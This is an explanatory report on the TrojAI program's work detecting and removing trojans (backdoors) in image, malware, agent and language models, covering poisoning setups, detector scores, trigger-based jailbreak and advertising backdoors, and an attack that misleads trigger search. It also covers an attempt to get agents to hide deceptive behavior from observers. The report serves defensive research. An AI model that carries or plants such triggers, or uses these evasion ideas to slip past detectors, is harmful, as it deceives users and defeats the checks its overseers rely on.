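Google's part in GARD led more directly to work on language models. Turek said that GARD had developed some of its algorithms with Google researchers. Carlini and colleagues later used Google's self-study course to test language models as attackers, though the targets were still image models.

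University groups are harder to trace because they can change subject while a grant is still running. The best place to look is the acknowledgments in their papers, which normally name the awards that funded the work. If a paper on language models from 2023 or 2024 credits GARD, that is good evidence that the group switched subjects during the GARD award, before any successor program funded the new work.

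Such a credit wouldn't show that DARPA ordered the shift. A professor may have followed the field, as many did after ChatGPT, and the program manager may only have allowed it. Papers also tend to list every award that supported anyone on the team, so a credit doesn't show how much of the money went to a particular paper. Proof that DARPA ordered the shift would have to come from the agency, for example in an amended contract or a statement by the program manager.

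DARPA's program page for GARD does not mention language models, and neither did Turek in the remarks that DefenseScoop reported. In March 2024, sixteen months after ChatGPT's release, he was still explaining GARD with the example of a sticker that makes a model mistake a tank for a school bus.

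## How did TrojAI search models for hidden trojans, and how well did it work?

TrojAI's detectors examined a finished model and estimated the probability that it contained a trojan. On most of the tasks before the program turned to language models, the best detectors gave a trojaned model a higher probability than a clean one at least nine times out of ten. They did much worse on models unlike the ones their designers had practiced on. Removing a trojan was harder than finding one, and nobody could show that a repaired model was clean.

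### How a round worked

The program ran as a series of rounds, each with a new set of models. In the first, in June 2020, the models classified road signs. Reese and colleagues describe how such a round went:

1. The testers made training pictures by pasting a traffic sign onto a street photograph. For about half the models, they also added a trigger, such as a red polygon, to some of the pictures and changed the labels on those pictures.
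2. They trained 1,200 models and published 1,000 of them with the answers. They kept the other 200 secret, half as a test set and half as a holdout set.
3. Each research team used the published models to develop a detector, packed it into a single file with all the software it needed, and uploaded the file to a shared folder.
4. A server at NIST, the standards institute, checked for new files about every ten minutes. It ran each detector on the test models inside a virtual machine with no network connection.
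5. The server scored the detector's answers and posted the result on a public leaderboard. A team could submit again after roughly 12 hours.

A team could submit repeatedly and tune its detector to the test set by trial and error, even without seeing the models. The holdout set was meant to expose this, because a detector tuned that way would do worse on models that had never counted toward its score.

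TrojAI aimed to produce software that could detect trojans unattended. The testers therefore did not send the models to the teams and ask for answers, since researchers could then have studied suspicious models by hand. This requirement was a burden for academic groups, who often have to step in to keep their code running.

IARPA lists four lead contractors: the chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley, the defense contractor Peraton and the research nonprofit SRI International. Several universities worked with them. Outsiders could also enter the rounds, but fewer did than Reese and colleagues had hoped.

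The testers eventually built 19,264 models for the rounds and made the triggers harder to find. Some triggers worked only on one kind of sign, in one position, or in one color. To teach a model such a rule, the testers also trained it on correctly labeled pictures with the polygon in the wrong place or on the wrong sign. Other triggers were Instagram-style color filters over the whole picture, which defeated any detector that assumed a trigger was a small patch.

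### Scoring a detector

The program's main metric was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC-AUC), which is the chance that a detector gives a random trojaned model a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gets 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.0.

Suppose a detector gives three trojaned models scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean models scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the nine possible pairs of a trojaned and a clean model, the trojaned model scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6. The ROC-AUC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89.

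ROC-AUC measures only how well a detector ranks trojaned models above clean ones. A buyer who has to accept or reject a model also needs a cutoff, and with a cutoff of 0.5 this detector would miss one of the three trojaned models and reject one of the three clean ones.

TrojAI originally scored detectors by cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A detector that assigns every model a 0.5 probability of having a trojan scores 0.69 (lower is better), and the early rounds set a target of half that. A detector that assigns a clean model a probability of 0.99 scores 4.6 on that model. In August 2020 a detector from Indiana University had a cross-entropy of 6.19, nine times worse than guessing, even though it ranked the models better than chance (its ROC-AUC was 0.71). The program switched to ROC-AUC because teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid such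 penalties, for example by keeping them away from 0 and 1.

A good ROC-AUC may still not be enough in practice. About half of TrojAI's models had trojans, but the share is presumably far smaller among models that people download or buy. The original solicitation gave a daily workload of 1,000 models. If one of those had a trojan, a detector that catches 90 percent of trojans and wrongly flags 10 percent of clean models would raise about 100 false alarms a day and find at most one trojan.

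### Weight analysis

The teams developed two main kinds of detector, one of which checks the statistics of a model's weights for signs of a trojan without running the model. This method is called weight analysis.

Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, found that a trojan can leave a trace in the last layer of an image classifier, which has a row of weights for each label. If a trigger has to turn any sign into "speed limit", the row for "speed limit" must respond to a much wider range of features than the other rows, and it tends to accumulate large positive weights. The researchers add up each row and test whether one total is an outlier. If five rows add up to 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 3.0, the gap below the largest total is 1.8, or 86 percent of the range, which would rarely happen by chance. The method is quick, but it is meant for triggers that work on every kind of input.

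Most weight-analysis detectors instead learned the signs of a trojan from the published models. ICSI's software calculated statistics on each layer's weights, such as the maximum, average and spread, and trained an ordinary classifier to use them to tell trojaned models from clean ones. It then checked new models by running the classifier on the same statistics.

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes a detector that uses the individual weights. It requires no knowledge of the trigger and never looks at the model's outputs. In the version that Reese and colleagues set out, the detector works as follows:

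1. It subtracts the weights of a reference model, such as the published model that the suspect's developer started from, so that mostly the changes remain.
2. It rescales the weights and picks the 25 blocks of them that best separated trojaned from clean models in the training set, then the best 1,000 weights within those blocks.
3. It multiplies each of these weights by a coefficient learned from the training set and adds up the results, plus a constant, to get a total z.
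4. It converts the total into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^−z). A total of 0 gives 0.5, and a total of 2 gives 0.88.

This works only if a given weight has the same role in every model. When developers train models from scratch, the units inside each layer end up in an arbitrary order, so the 500th weight in one model doesn't correspond to the 500th in another. The detector can avoid this problem by sorting the weights in each block by value. In a separate competition whose models were trained from random weights, sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for small networks that read handwritten digits. But on a set of TrojAI models that the testers had adapted from published ones, sorting lowered it from 1.0 to 0.80 for one common design, because it discarded meaningful information about the weights' positions.

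### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion tests a model for trojans by searching for an input pattern that would activate one. The search uses the gradient, which attackers also use to make adversarial examples.

The standard form of the search for images has two unknowns, a pattern p and a mask m. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which says how much of the pattern to show there. Stamping the pattern onto a picture x gives

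(1 − m) × x + m × p

The search picks a label t that the attacker might be aiming for, and looks for the m and p that minimize

average error of the model on the stamped pictures, if t were the right answer + λ × sum of the mask values

The first term is small when the stamp makes the model answer t for nearly every picture, and the second is small when the stamp covers few pixels. The number λ sets how much weight the second term gets. Without that term, the search could return a stamp that covers each picture with a speed limit sign.

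The software starts with a random stamp and a handful of clean pictures. It calculates the gradient, adjusts the stamp slightly to reduce the total, and repeats this hundreds of times. Then it does the same for the next label. For a clean model, every label might need a stamp of about 400 pixels. If one label needs only 30, training has probably given the model a shortcut to that label. Reese and colleagues credit an earlier defense, Neural Cleanse, with the idea of reconstructing a trigger for each label and comparing the results.

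Searching every label is slow, and it is slower for triggers that work on only one kind of sign, because the search must cover pairs of original and target labels. A model with 100 labels has 9,900 such pairs. K-Arm, a detector from Purdue University, saves time by working briefly on one candidate and then choosing again. It favors labels whose stamp is already small or shrinking fast, but it chooses partly at random so that it doesn't abandon the right label if its stamp starts out large. In one TrojAI model, the stamp for the true target was larger than many others until the fifth round of the search. K-Arm cut scanning time by 62 to 99 percent compared with earlier methods and was slightly more accurate.

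When trigger inversion succeeds, it produces a candidate trigger that a person can inspect and test, while weight analysis produces only a probability. But inversion relies on the gradient leading toward the trigger, and an attacker can interfere with that. GRASP, for example, plants a trojan so that the model's output changes around the trigger in a way that misleads the search, without making the trojan less effective. The solicitation had barred performers from inventing attacks, but Reese and colleagues include GRASP among the performers' work.

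### From road signs to malware

In 2021 the rounds moved to models that read text, for instance to judge whether a review is positive. The triggers were words or short phrases. Words can't be changed gradually, so Purdue's detector PICCOLO replaced the unknown trigger word with a probability for each word in the vocabulary and gradually adjusted those probabilities. This gave it a set of likely trigger words, and it then checked whether the model was unusually sensitive to any of them. PICCOLO achieved a ROC-AUC of around 0.9 on 3,839 models, most of them from TrojAI.

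The object detection rounds began in 2022. A trigger could now make a detector miss an object, report one that wasn't there or put the box in the wrong place. For example, a patch on a zebra could make the detector miss that zebra but still find the rest of the herd. Each picture has many possible boxes, which made the search far larger. Several existing scanners averaged 50 hours per model, but the time limit was ten minutes. Purdue's ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds by searching only for polygon-shaped patches and focusing on the most promising boxes.

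In 2023 the testers moved on to agents trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. In the first of these rounds, agents had to cross a grid to a green square while avoiding lava, and the trigger made trojaned agents step into the lava. SRI measured how much each part of an agent's view counted for or against each move. In the example that Reese and colleagues show, nothing in the trojaned agent's view counts against stepping into the lava. SRI's detector scored 0.99 in this round and, without any adjustment, 0.98 in a second round, where the lava was in random places and the trigger was a cross of lava squares. The testers also tried to get agents to learn on their own to hide deceptive behavior until no observer could stop them. No agent learned to do this, although the testers could easily plant such behavior.

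The malware rounds used models that classify files or network traffic as harmless or malicious. The testers added the trigger to harmless training examples and left the labels correct. The models learned to associate the trigger with harmless examples, so they could classify malware that carried it as harmless.

The table gives the best ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each method in selected rounds. A dash means they list none.

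| Round | Task | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Road signs | – | 0.91 |
| February 2021 | Road signs | – | 0.93 |
| April 2021 | Positive or negative text | – | 0.94 |
| August 2022 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Road signs | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| December 2022 | Malicious PDFs | 0.99 | – |
| February 2023 | Object detection, more varied | 0.75 | 0.93 |
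| July 2023 | Agent avoiding lava | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| August 2023 | Answering questions about a text | 0.97 | – |
| November 2023 | Malicious Android apps | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| February 2024 | Botnet traffic | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Reese and colleagues count SRI's result for the lava agent as trigger inversion, although they acknowledge that the method doesn't explicitly reconstruct a trigger. The table leaves out the March 2021 text round, which teams solved immediately and in which some supposedly clean models turned out to be poisoned.

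### Larger models and unfamiliar settings

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis gets worse as models grow. The best evidence is an ICSI experiment that varied only the models, not the dataset or type of trigger, and found that the detector became less accurate as the models got larger. A large model can spread a trojan over many tiny changes, which are harder to spot than the bigger changes a small model needs. Larger models also give the detector more statistics to consider, so it needs more examples to learn which ones matter.

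Model size doesn't explain the scores across rounds very well, though. The question-answering models from August 2023 averaged about 570 megabytes, nearly twice the 300 megabytes of the object detectors from February 2023, yet weight analysis scored 0.97 on the question-answering models and 0.75 on the object detectors. Both sets came with about 120 training models and three model designs. But the object detectors had learned from several kinds of pictures, including street scenes from a video game and photographs of circuit boards, and had more varied triggers. The ordinary differences between these models probably made the traces of a trojan harder to detect.

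This fits with a second finding, that detectors became too closely adapted to the round they were built for. The testers took detectors from three of the early image rounds and ran them on models from the other two. The models in all three rounds classified road signs, but the triggers and the training differed. A detector from Arm and San Diego that did well in December 2020 did badly on the rounds before and after it. SRI's detectors for February 2021 did well on that round but not on the two earlier ones. The Purdue group improved with each round, and some of its last detectors also worked well on the August 2020 models and tolerably on those from December.

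Detectors also overfitted in the narrower sense of memorizing their training examples. In February 2021, three of the Purdue group's early submissions did very well on the published models but poorly on the hidden ones. The group's next submission did worse on the published models but well enough on the hidden ones to meet the round's target. The testers found no sign that teams had tuned their detectors to the test set, since the detectors scored about as well on the holdout set.

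The testers later published fewer training models to force teams to develop more general methods. The first round had 1,000 and the botnet round only 48, which may partly explain the botnet round's low scores. SRI had found that training one of its image detectors on ten times as many models raised its accuracy by about 10 percent. Someone screening a model in practice may have no training set unless they build trojaned models of the same kind themselves.

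Moving a method to another kind of task was even harder. A detector from SRI examined how a model's weights would change in response to suspected triggers. It scored 0.90 on road signs and 0.91 on PDFs, but 0.51 on the object detectors of February 2023, about the same as guessing. The linear detector fell from 0.99 on road signs to 0.52 on the same object detectors. Trigger inversion did better in that round, but only because the Purdue group had built ODSCAN for object detection. The general approach of inversion worked for both images and text, but researchers had to write largely new software for each kind of task.

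The testers also tried to work out which models were hard to judge. In September 2022, detectors were right about 76 percent of the time on models with fewer than 15 labels and 87 percent on the rest. But some patterns reversed between rounds. Trojans were harder to find in less accurate models in February 2021 and in more accurate ones in September 2022. The testers estimated that their settings for the February 2021 round allowed some 900 million models, and they had examined about 300. They wanted to run old detectors on the newer models to see what had changed, but the old detectors could no longer open them after an update to the underlying software.

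### Natural trojans

A natural trojan is a weakness that acts like a planted trojan but arises by accident, usually because the model learned a misleading shortcut from its training data. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that has seen cows mostly on grass and so associates grass with cows. An attacker who discovers such a shortcut can exploit it.

As the Army Research Office had expected, trigger inversion also finds natural trojans, which are weaknesses in clean models, and so raises false alarms. Natural trojans were common in the August 2020 round, for which the testers had not used adversarial training. The testers made later models more resistant to adversarial examples, but false alarms remained a major problem throughout the program.

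Purdue's Ex-Ray can partly distinguish natural trojans from planted ones. It assumes that a natural trigger uses features that distinguish two labels. If two men, Alex and Brian, differ only in their noses, giving Alex Brian's nose makes a model classify him as Brian, and the reverse swap works too. A trigger that resembles Brian's nose is therefore natural, because it is part of what Brian looks like.

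To check whether a suspected trigger is just a natural difference between two labels, Ex-Ray takes clean pictures of both and finds the smallest set of internal values it can swap between them to make the model give each the other's label. It then finds the set that explains the suspected trigger's effect. If the two sets largely overlap, Ex-Ray treats the trigger as natural and dismisses the alarm.

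Trojans are harder to distinguish from accidental weaknesses in object detectors. Patches that exploit accidental weaknesses could fool a clean model more than 50 percent of the time. When ODSCAN reconstructed real triggers, its imperfect copies often worked only 50 to 70 percent of the time. Attack success rate alone could not separate the two, so ODSCAN also used the model's confidence in each box.

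The buyer of a model can be wrong to dismiss a natural trojan as a false alarm. Nobody planted the weakness, but an attacker may still be able to use it. Reese and colleagues suggest using the same search methods to find and repair such flaws.

### Combining detectors

Different teams' detectors made different mistakes, so combining them might catch trojans that one alone would miss. In February 2021, the Purdue group's detectors seemed to be affected more by models with few labels, and SRI's by models with many.

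Ex-Ray checks the triggers that another detector has found, so it can work with any team's inversion software. Adding it to a scanner from SRI improved overall accuracy by 2 to 15 percent. The gain was larger with older scanners that produced more false alarms, at 25 percent for Neural Cleanse and 17 to 41 percent for ABS.

Peraton and Indiana University proposed a different combination, using weight analysis as a quick first screening and trigger inversion to confirm whether the models it flagged had trojans. This is attractive for small models, which weight analysis can screen quickly. ICSI's weight analysis took 613 seconds for the 120 test models in the PDF round, or about 5 seconds per model. For the object detectors of February 2023, it took more than 34 hours, or about 11 minutes per model. It was no faster than ODSCAN in that round and much less accurate.

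### Removing a trojan

The program's managers extended TrojAI in 2022 and added trojan removal to its aims. With detection alone, an owner can only discard a suspicious model, which may waste months of training. Owners can also apply removal to every model without checking for trojans first.

Some teams changed the model itself, some screened its inputs, and some altered the inputs to destroy any trigger.

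Pruning changes the model by deleting units that seem to serve only the trojan, such as those that a reconstructed trigger activates. Another way is to train the model to ignore the trigger, which requires a good reconstruction of it. Purdue cut the attack success rate from 98.7 to 5.8 percent using triggers that one of its text detectors had reconstructed.

SEAM, a method from Peraton and Indiana University, removes a trojan without identifying its trigger. It first trains the model on clean pictures with random labels, until the model can no longer do its proper task or respond to the trigger. It then retrains the model on a small number of correctly labeled pictures. This restores the proper task but not the trojan, because none of the pictures contains the trigger.

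Boston University's team blurred each picture slightly before giving it to the unmodified model, because triggers often consist of sharp detail. SRI trained a separate network to compare the model's internal values for a new picture with those for up to 300 reference pictures. One version of SRI's method rejects suspicious pictures, and the other corrects the internal values so the model still gives the right answer.

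A repair can fail by leaving the trojan in place or by damaging the model. TrojAI's score for removal, Fidelity, combines the two:

Fidelity = (attack success rate before − attack success rate after) / attack success rate before × accuracy after / accuracy before

Accuracy is measured on inputs without a trigger. If a repair cuts the attack success rate from 90 to 9 percent and accuracy from 95 to 90 percent, Fidelity is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.85. A clean model has no attack to reduce, so the first factor is set to 1 and Fidelity depends only on the loss of accuracy.

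In June 2024 the testers opened a removal round for road-sign models. Reese and colleagues compare SRI's two methods with simple pruning:

| Method | Attack success rate after | Accuracy, trojaned models | Accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious pictures | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting internal values | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

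(The last figure is also given as 0.94.) Pruning did worse than its score suggests. Software that changes nothing gets a Fidelity of 0 on a trojaned model and 1 on a clean one, so it would average 0.5 on an even mixture. If about half the models in this test set were trojaned, as in TrojAI overall, pruning was hardly better than doing nothing, and it ruined many clean models.

SRI's correction method did very well, but on only 24 test models. SRI had also trained it on 288 road-sign models, half of them with patch triggers, so its training included similar trojans. In a separate test, the attack success rate rose from 18 to 29 percent when the reference pictures came from a different source than the model's data.

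An attack that works 7 percent of the time still succeeds about once in 14 attempts, and an attacker may be able to try again. The testers could measure the remaining success rate because they had planted the triggers themselves. An owner who doesn't know the trigger can't measure it, and a search that finds nothing may have missed a trojan.

Most of the methods also assume that trojans look a certain way, such as having sharp detail or being a small patch, and an attacker who knows the assumption can design a trojan that doesn't fit it. Other researchers have adapted randomized smoothing, which some GARD teams used to obtain their guarantees, to defend against trojans by adding noise during training. TrojAI's buyer can't use this defense because they receive a model that somebody else has already trained.

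## What happened when TrojAI turned to language models?

TrojAI tested detectors on language models only in its final year. In April 2024, the best detectors separated trojaned language models from clean ones perfectly. In the next detection round, the trojans were subtler, and no detector did much better than guessing. Software for removing trojans barely beat doing nothing. The program's final report concluded that language models had made traditional detection methods obsolete.

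The table shows the program's three language-model rounds, as Reese and colleagues report them.

| Round | Task | Published models | Hidden test models | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Detection | 12 | 12 | ROC-AUC 1.00 |
| October 2024 | Detection | 11 | 136 | ROC-AUC below 0.6 |
| October 2024 | Removal | 2 | 21 | Fidelity 0.52 |

### Waiting for open weights

TrojAI's teams had worked on text since 2021, but on small models that each did one job, such as judging whether a review was positive. OpenAI had released GPT-3, a far more general model, in June 2020, but only as an online service, so the program could not use it. The testers needed a model's weights to plant a trojan in it, the research teams needed them for weight analysis, and the test server had no network connection for querying a model hosted elsewhere.

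Reese and colleagues say Meta's release of LLaMA in February 2023 made the work possible. Researchers could already download some language models, including the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, but LLaMA was among the first capable ones. TrojAI's first language-model round began 14 months after LLaMA's release.

Even with the weights available, the testers couldn't afford to train language models from scratch, as they had done with the early road-sign classifiers. Instead, they fine-tuned published models, which means they continued training them on a smaller set of examples. They could also make far fewer models. The three rounds used 194, about 1 percent of all the models the testers built for TrojAI, but those took up a quarter of the program's storage.

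Fine-tuning should have made the trojans easier to find, since weight analysis works better when analysts can compare a suspect model with the published model it came from. For that reason, the testers had avoided fine-tuning where they could.

### The April 2024 round

The first round, llm-pretrain-apr2024, used versions of Llama 2. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2024) describes the published half of the models, which the testers had trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. They altered some by ordinary fine-tuning and others by LoRA, which takes less computation because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

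Each trojan paired a fixed trigger phrase with a fixed target phrase, which the model was supposed to produce word for word when the trigger appeared in the input. A trojaned model could enter the round only if its attack success rate was above 0.95. Models also had to score above 0.38 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores 0.25, to ensure that the training had not ruined them.

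The four best detectors all scored a ROC-AUC of 1.0. Among them, Reese and colleagues list one from Purdue with a cross-entropy of 0.32 and one from SRI with a cross-entropy of 0.28. A detector that always gave the right answer a probability of about 73 or 76 percent, respectively, would get the same cross-entropies, so the ranking was perfect but the predictions were not especially confident.

The testers soon saw that the fixed phrases had made the round too easy, because a detector could recover a whole phrase from its first word. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer". Those three words rarely occurred together in the model's original training data but appeared together repeatedly during fine-tuning. As a result, when the model was given the word "mercury" and asked to continue, it always added "laboratory thermometer". The target phrases could be recovered in the same way.

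### Why searching for a trigger fails on text

Trigger inversion had been TrojAI's most successful approach on larger models. It improves a candidate trigger by making many small changes to it, which isn't possible with tokens because there is no token a tenth of the way from "mercury" to "treaty".

Trying every possible trigger is hopeless. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000⁵, or about 3.4 × 10²², possible five-token triggers. Software that tested a million every second would need about a billion years.

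Purdue's earlier text detectors, such as PICCOLO, had partly got around this by searching over weighted mixtures of words. But the best mixture may not match any actual word, so another detector, DBS, gradually forces the weight onto a single token. If it does this too early, the search gets stuck on a word that doesn't activate the trojan.

That worked on models with a short list of possible answers, which the software could try one at a time. But an attacker can train a language model to produce any text, and there are about 10⁹⁰ possible target texts of 20 tokens. Without a specific target, the software can't calculate the error it is supposed to reduce.

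### Searching for the target instead

Purdue's detector for the April round, BAIT, looks for the target phrase rather than the trigger, using the same leak the testers had noticed.

Suppose an attacker has trained a model to answer "Click this link for more information" whenever the trigger appears. Without the trigger, the model will almost never start an answer that way. But in every poisoned example "this" came after "Click", and "link" came after "this". If the detector itself writes "Click" as the first word of the answer, the model is likely to supply the others. Reese and colleagues set out the procedure, which in outline runs as follows:

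1. BAIT takes a set of ordinary prompts with no trigger in them.
2. It picks a token from the vocabulary and adds it to the end of every prompt, as if the model had begun its answer with it.
3. It reads the probabilities that the model gives for the next token, averages them over the prompts, and adds the most likely token. When the model is uncertain, BAIT follows several candidates, and it drops those that look unpromising.
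4. It repeats this until it has a whole phrase, and scores the phrase by how likely the model was to produce it.
5. It does the same for every other token in the vocabulary. If any phrase scores above 0.9, it reports a trojan.

For Llama 2, this means trying 32,000 starting points instead of 3.4 × 10²² triggers. The Purdue group also proved that, under certain assumptions about how the attacker trained the model, the later words of the target keep a high average probability once the first word is in place.

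The group tested BAIT on 125 language models, about half of them trojaned. Twelve came from TrojAI, and the group fine-tuned another 110 from four open models with seven or eight billion parameters. The other three were OpenAI models that the group trojaned through the company's fine-tuning service, using 200 examples, 20 of them poisoned. BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98. DBS and four other methods that search for text triggers averaged 0.61, even though the group adapted them to look for a trigger and a target together and counted near matches as successes. When the group required an exact match, those methods found nothing in nearly all of the models.

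OpenAI doesn't release the weights of these models. BAIT needs only the probabilities of the next token, so a customer may be able to scan a model without having its weights.

The comparison favors BAIT in one respect, because every trojan in it had a fixed target phrase, which is the kind BAIT was designed to find. The Purdue group also made most of the test models.

### How much twelve models can prove

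A perfect score on 12 models is unlikely to be luck. If six were trojaned, a detector that guessed at random would have a 1 in 924 chance of ranking all six above the six clean ones. But 12 models are too few to distinguish a perfect detector from a good one. A detector with a true ROC-AUC of 0.9 would still get a perfect score on six of each about one time in five, if its scores for trojaned and clean models each follow a bell curve.

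The round also had no holdout set to expose detectors that teams had tuned to the test models. There is good evidence that the Purdue group had not tuned BAIT this way. When the testers later issued a revised version of the round, the group's first submission scored 1.00 with no adjustment, weeks before any other team submitted anything.

The entry rules are a bigger problem. The testers admitted only trojans that worked more than 95 percent of the time, which filled the round with the most conspicuous ones. They later tried the four best detectors on 12 models whose trojans produced the target less reliably, and the performance of some fell to near chance.

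One would expect this if the detectors relied on how thoroughly the model had memorized its target phrase. A model that has learned the phrase less well gives each successive word a lower probability, so the phrase may never reach BAIT's cutoff of 0.9.

An attacker might accept a weaker trojan if it is more likely to evade the detector. Someone using a chatbot can usually repeat a request, so a trigger that works one time in five is still useful. Reese and colleagues also cite BackdoorLLM, a benchmark of attacks on language models, which found that even trojans with low success rates can make jailbreaks considerably more likely to succeed.

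### Trojans without a fixed answer

After the April round, the testers kept fixed trigger words but stopped using fixed targets. They had a Llama model write poisoned versions of the answers in a public question-and-answer dataset. The trojaned model learned to give normal answers without the trigger and poisoned answers with it.

In one of these trojans, the model answered the question correctly and then advertised a made-up product related to it. The model could generate new advertisements to suit questions that were not in its training data. Two other models, built on Google's Gemma 2, became condescending when the user's message contained a particular word, "thick" for one model and "seriously" for the other.

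A method like BAIT has little to detect here. The advertisement in a response about gardening shares few words with the one in a response about tax, so no single phrase follows reliably from its first word. The detector would have to recognize a tendency to advertise without being told to look for advertising.

In the detection round of October 2024, llm-instruct-oct2024, every submitted detector scored a ROC-AUC below 0.6. The round had 136 test models. If half were trojaned, random guessing would score between 0.4 and 0.6 about 95 percent of the time, so no detector was clearly better than chance. The detectors' cross-entropies were above 1.0, worse than the 0.69 they would have gotten by always answering 0.5, so some of them were evidently confident and wrong.

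The subtler trojans are the obvious explanation, but other factors may have contributed. The teams had only 11 published models to practice on, and the program was in its last months. Detectors in earlier fields had often improved over several rounds, but there was only one round for this kind of trojan.

TrojAI has not established which features of a language model make its trojans harder to find, although it had done so at least roughly for other kinds of model. Reese and colleagues left the April round out of that analysis because it had only 12 test models, which varied in 16 ways. They left out the October round because the detectors performed too poorly for their mistakes to be informative.

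### Removing trojans from language models

In the removal round, mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024, the teams' task was to repair 21 models after practicing on two. The testers again scored repairs by Fidelity, with the MMLU score in place of accuracy.

The table shows six entries from the leaderboard as of late December 2024. The MMLU scores are for the trojaned models, and the clean models scored nearly the same.

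| Entry | Attack success rate after | MMLU after | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading entry | 66% | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| SRI | 59% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| The testers' sample software | 76% | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Peraton and Indiana University | 76% | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| SRI and Stony Brook University | 41% | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| PL-GIFT | 58% | 0.23 | 0.22 |

The leaderboard's averages imply that 12 of the 21 models were trojaned and nine were clean. Software that changes nothing would score only on the clean models, for an average of 9/21, or 0.43. The leading entry scored 0.52, and three of the six scored below 0.43. The testers' sample, a template meant to show teams how to package their software, came third.

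Based on the averages, the leading entry's Fidelity on the trojaned models alone was a little under 0.2. The triggers probably worked about 80 percent of the time before any repair and still worked 66 percent of the time after the best repair. SRI's best method for road signs had reduced that rate to 7 percent.

The last two entries both reduced the models to an MMLU score of about 0.25, which is what a model gets by picking answers at random. The triggers still worked 41 and 58 percent of the time. A repair can apparently destroy most of a language model's knowledge before it removes the trojan, perhaps because the altered behavior, being condescending, requires so little knowledge.

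SRI had developed a method called Tele-LoRA for this kind of repair. It runs harmless sentences through the suspect model, records the model's internal values, and feeds them to a second, much smaller network. That network predicts LoRA weights that should suppress the trojan, and the owner merges them into the model. The small network has only 30,000 adjustable parameters, so SRI could train it on very few trojaned models. The owner also doesn't have to fine-tune the suspect model, which would take much more memory than running it.

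SRI tested the method mainly on jailbreaks. It trained the small network on a version of Llama it had fine-tuned to resist them, and the network then produced useful corrections for a smaller Llama model and a Gemma model. The result is promising, but most developers want their models to resist jailbreaks anyway. An unknown trojan is harder to correct because the model's owner doesn't know what the correction should suppress.

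### Looking inside the models

Some of TrojAI's researchers tried to find out what a trojan looks like inside a language model, hoping this would lead to better detectors. A team at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute tried linear probes and sparse autoencoders.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal values as it processes text. The team trained probes to detect whether a trigger was present. The probes' scores averaged 0.998 out of 1 on trojans whose target came immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the target could come anywhere later in the text. The drop makes sense because a model that has to produce the target immediately must already be preparing it when it reads the trigger.

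The scores show that a trojan leaves a trace in the model's internal values, but they don't give a defender a way to find the trojan. The team trained the probes on texts containing the known triggers, and somebody who already has the trigger can confirm the trojan by typing it in. Probes might still help an owner who has recovered one trigger and wants to block inputs that activate the trojan with a disguised version of it.

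An inspector can use a sparse autoencoder without knowing the trigger in advance. The values inside a language model are hard to interpret because each one tends to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to represent those values as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognizable idea. If a trojan had its own feature, an inspector might find it by going through the list.

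The team tried this on an older and smaller type of model, RoBERTa, which TrojAI had used for answering questions about a text. Reese and colleagues describe the experiment:

- The team chose one trojaned model and one clean one. The trojaned model gave "playfully" as its answer whenever that word appeared in the text.
- It trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on each of the model's 12 layers. Many of the features made sense to a reader. One responded to words about quantity, for instance, and another to words about music and other media.
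- It then compared three kinds of text, containing the trigger, a harmless word in its place, or neither. To keep differences in subject matter from confusing the result, it recorded the active features only at neutral words, such as a year or the name of a city.

The team expected the trigger to change the active features much more in the trojaned model than in the clean one, but it did not isolate any feature specific to the trojan. Because the team studied only one trojaned model, the result is weak evidence of whether the technique could work on others. The trojan was also very simple and may not have affected how the model represented a year or a city elsewhere in the text.

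The testers separately looked at attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word affects the way a language model processes the others. They used a Llama 2 model from an academic competition whose safety training could be switched off by the trigger "CalatheaOrnata". The model refused a request for help robbing a bank, but agreed when the request included the trigger. The trigger received far more attention than most of the other words in the request.

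They then compared the two condescending Gemma models with a clean one, using five prompts for each trigger. Each trojaned model paid more attention to its own trigger than the other models did. A scanner could in principle look for words that attract suspiciously high attention, but it would first have to include the right word in a prompt. It would also raise false alarms, because punctuation and the markers that separate speakers in a conversation attract a lot of attention even in clean models.

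### Did language models make detection obsolete?

According to the final report's summary, the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of new attacks make traditional methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". In *Trojan force*, the journalist Sawers (2026) attributed this to how people use language models. An image classifier does one narrow task, while a language model answers open-ended requests and takes the whole conversation into account, so an attacker has many more places to put a trigger.

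The perfect scores from April 2024 are consistent with this, because the winning method, BAIT, wasn't a traditional one. It didn't try to reconstruct the trigger, and it could skip that step only because the attacker had chosen a fixed phrase as the target. The older text searches, which do try to reconstruct a trigger, averaged 0.61 in Purdue's comparison.

"Computationally infeasible" is therefore a fair description of searching for an unknown trigger by brute force, but it goes too far as a description of detection in general. BAIT is a practical scanner for one important class of trojan, which includes those that make a model print a particular malicious command or link. The evidence that subtler trojans can't be detected comes from one round that lasted a few months, in which the teams had 11 models to learn from. It shows that they had no working method at the end of 2024, but another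 year of work might have produced one.

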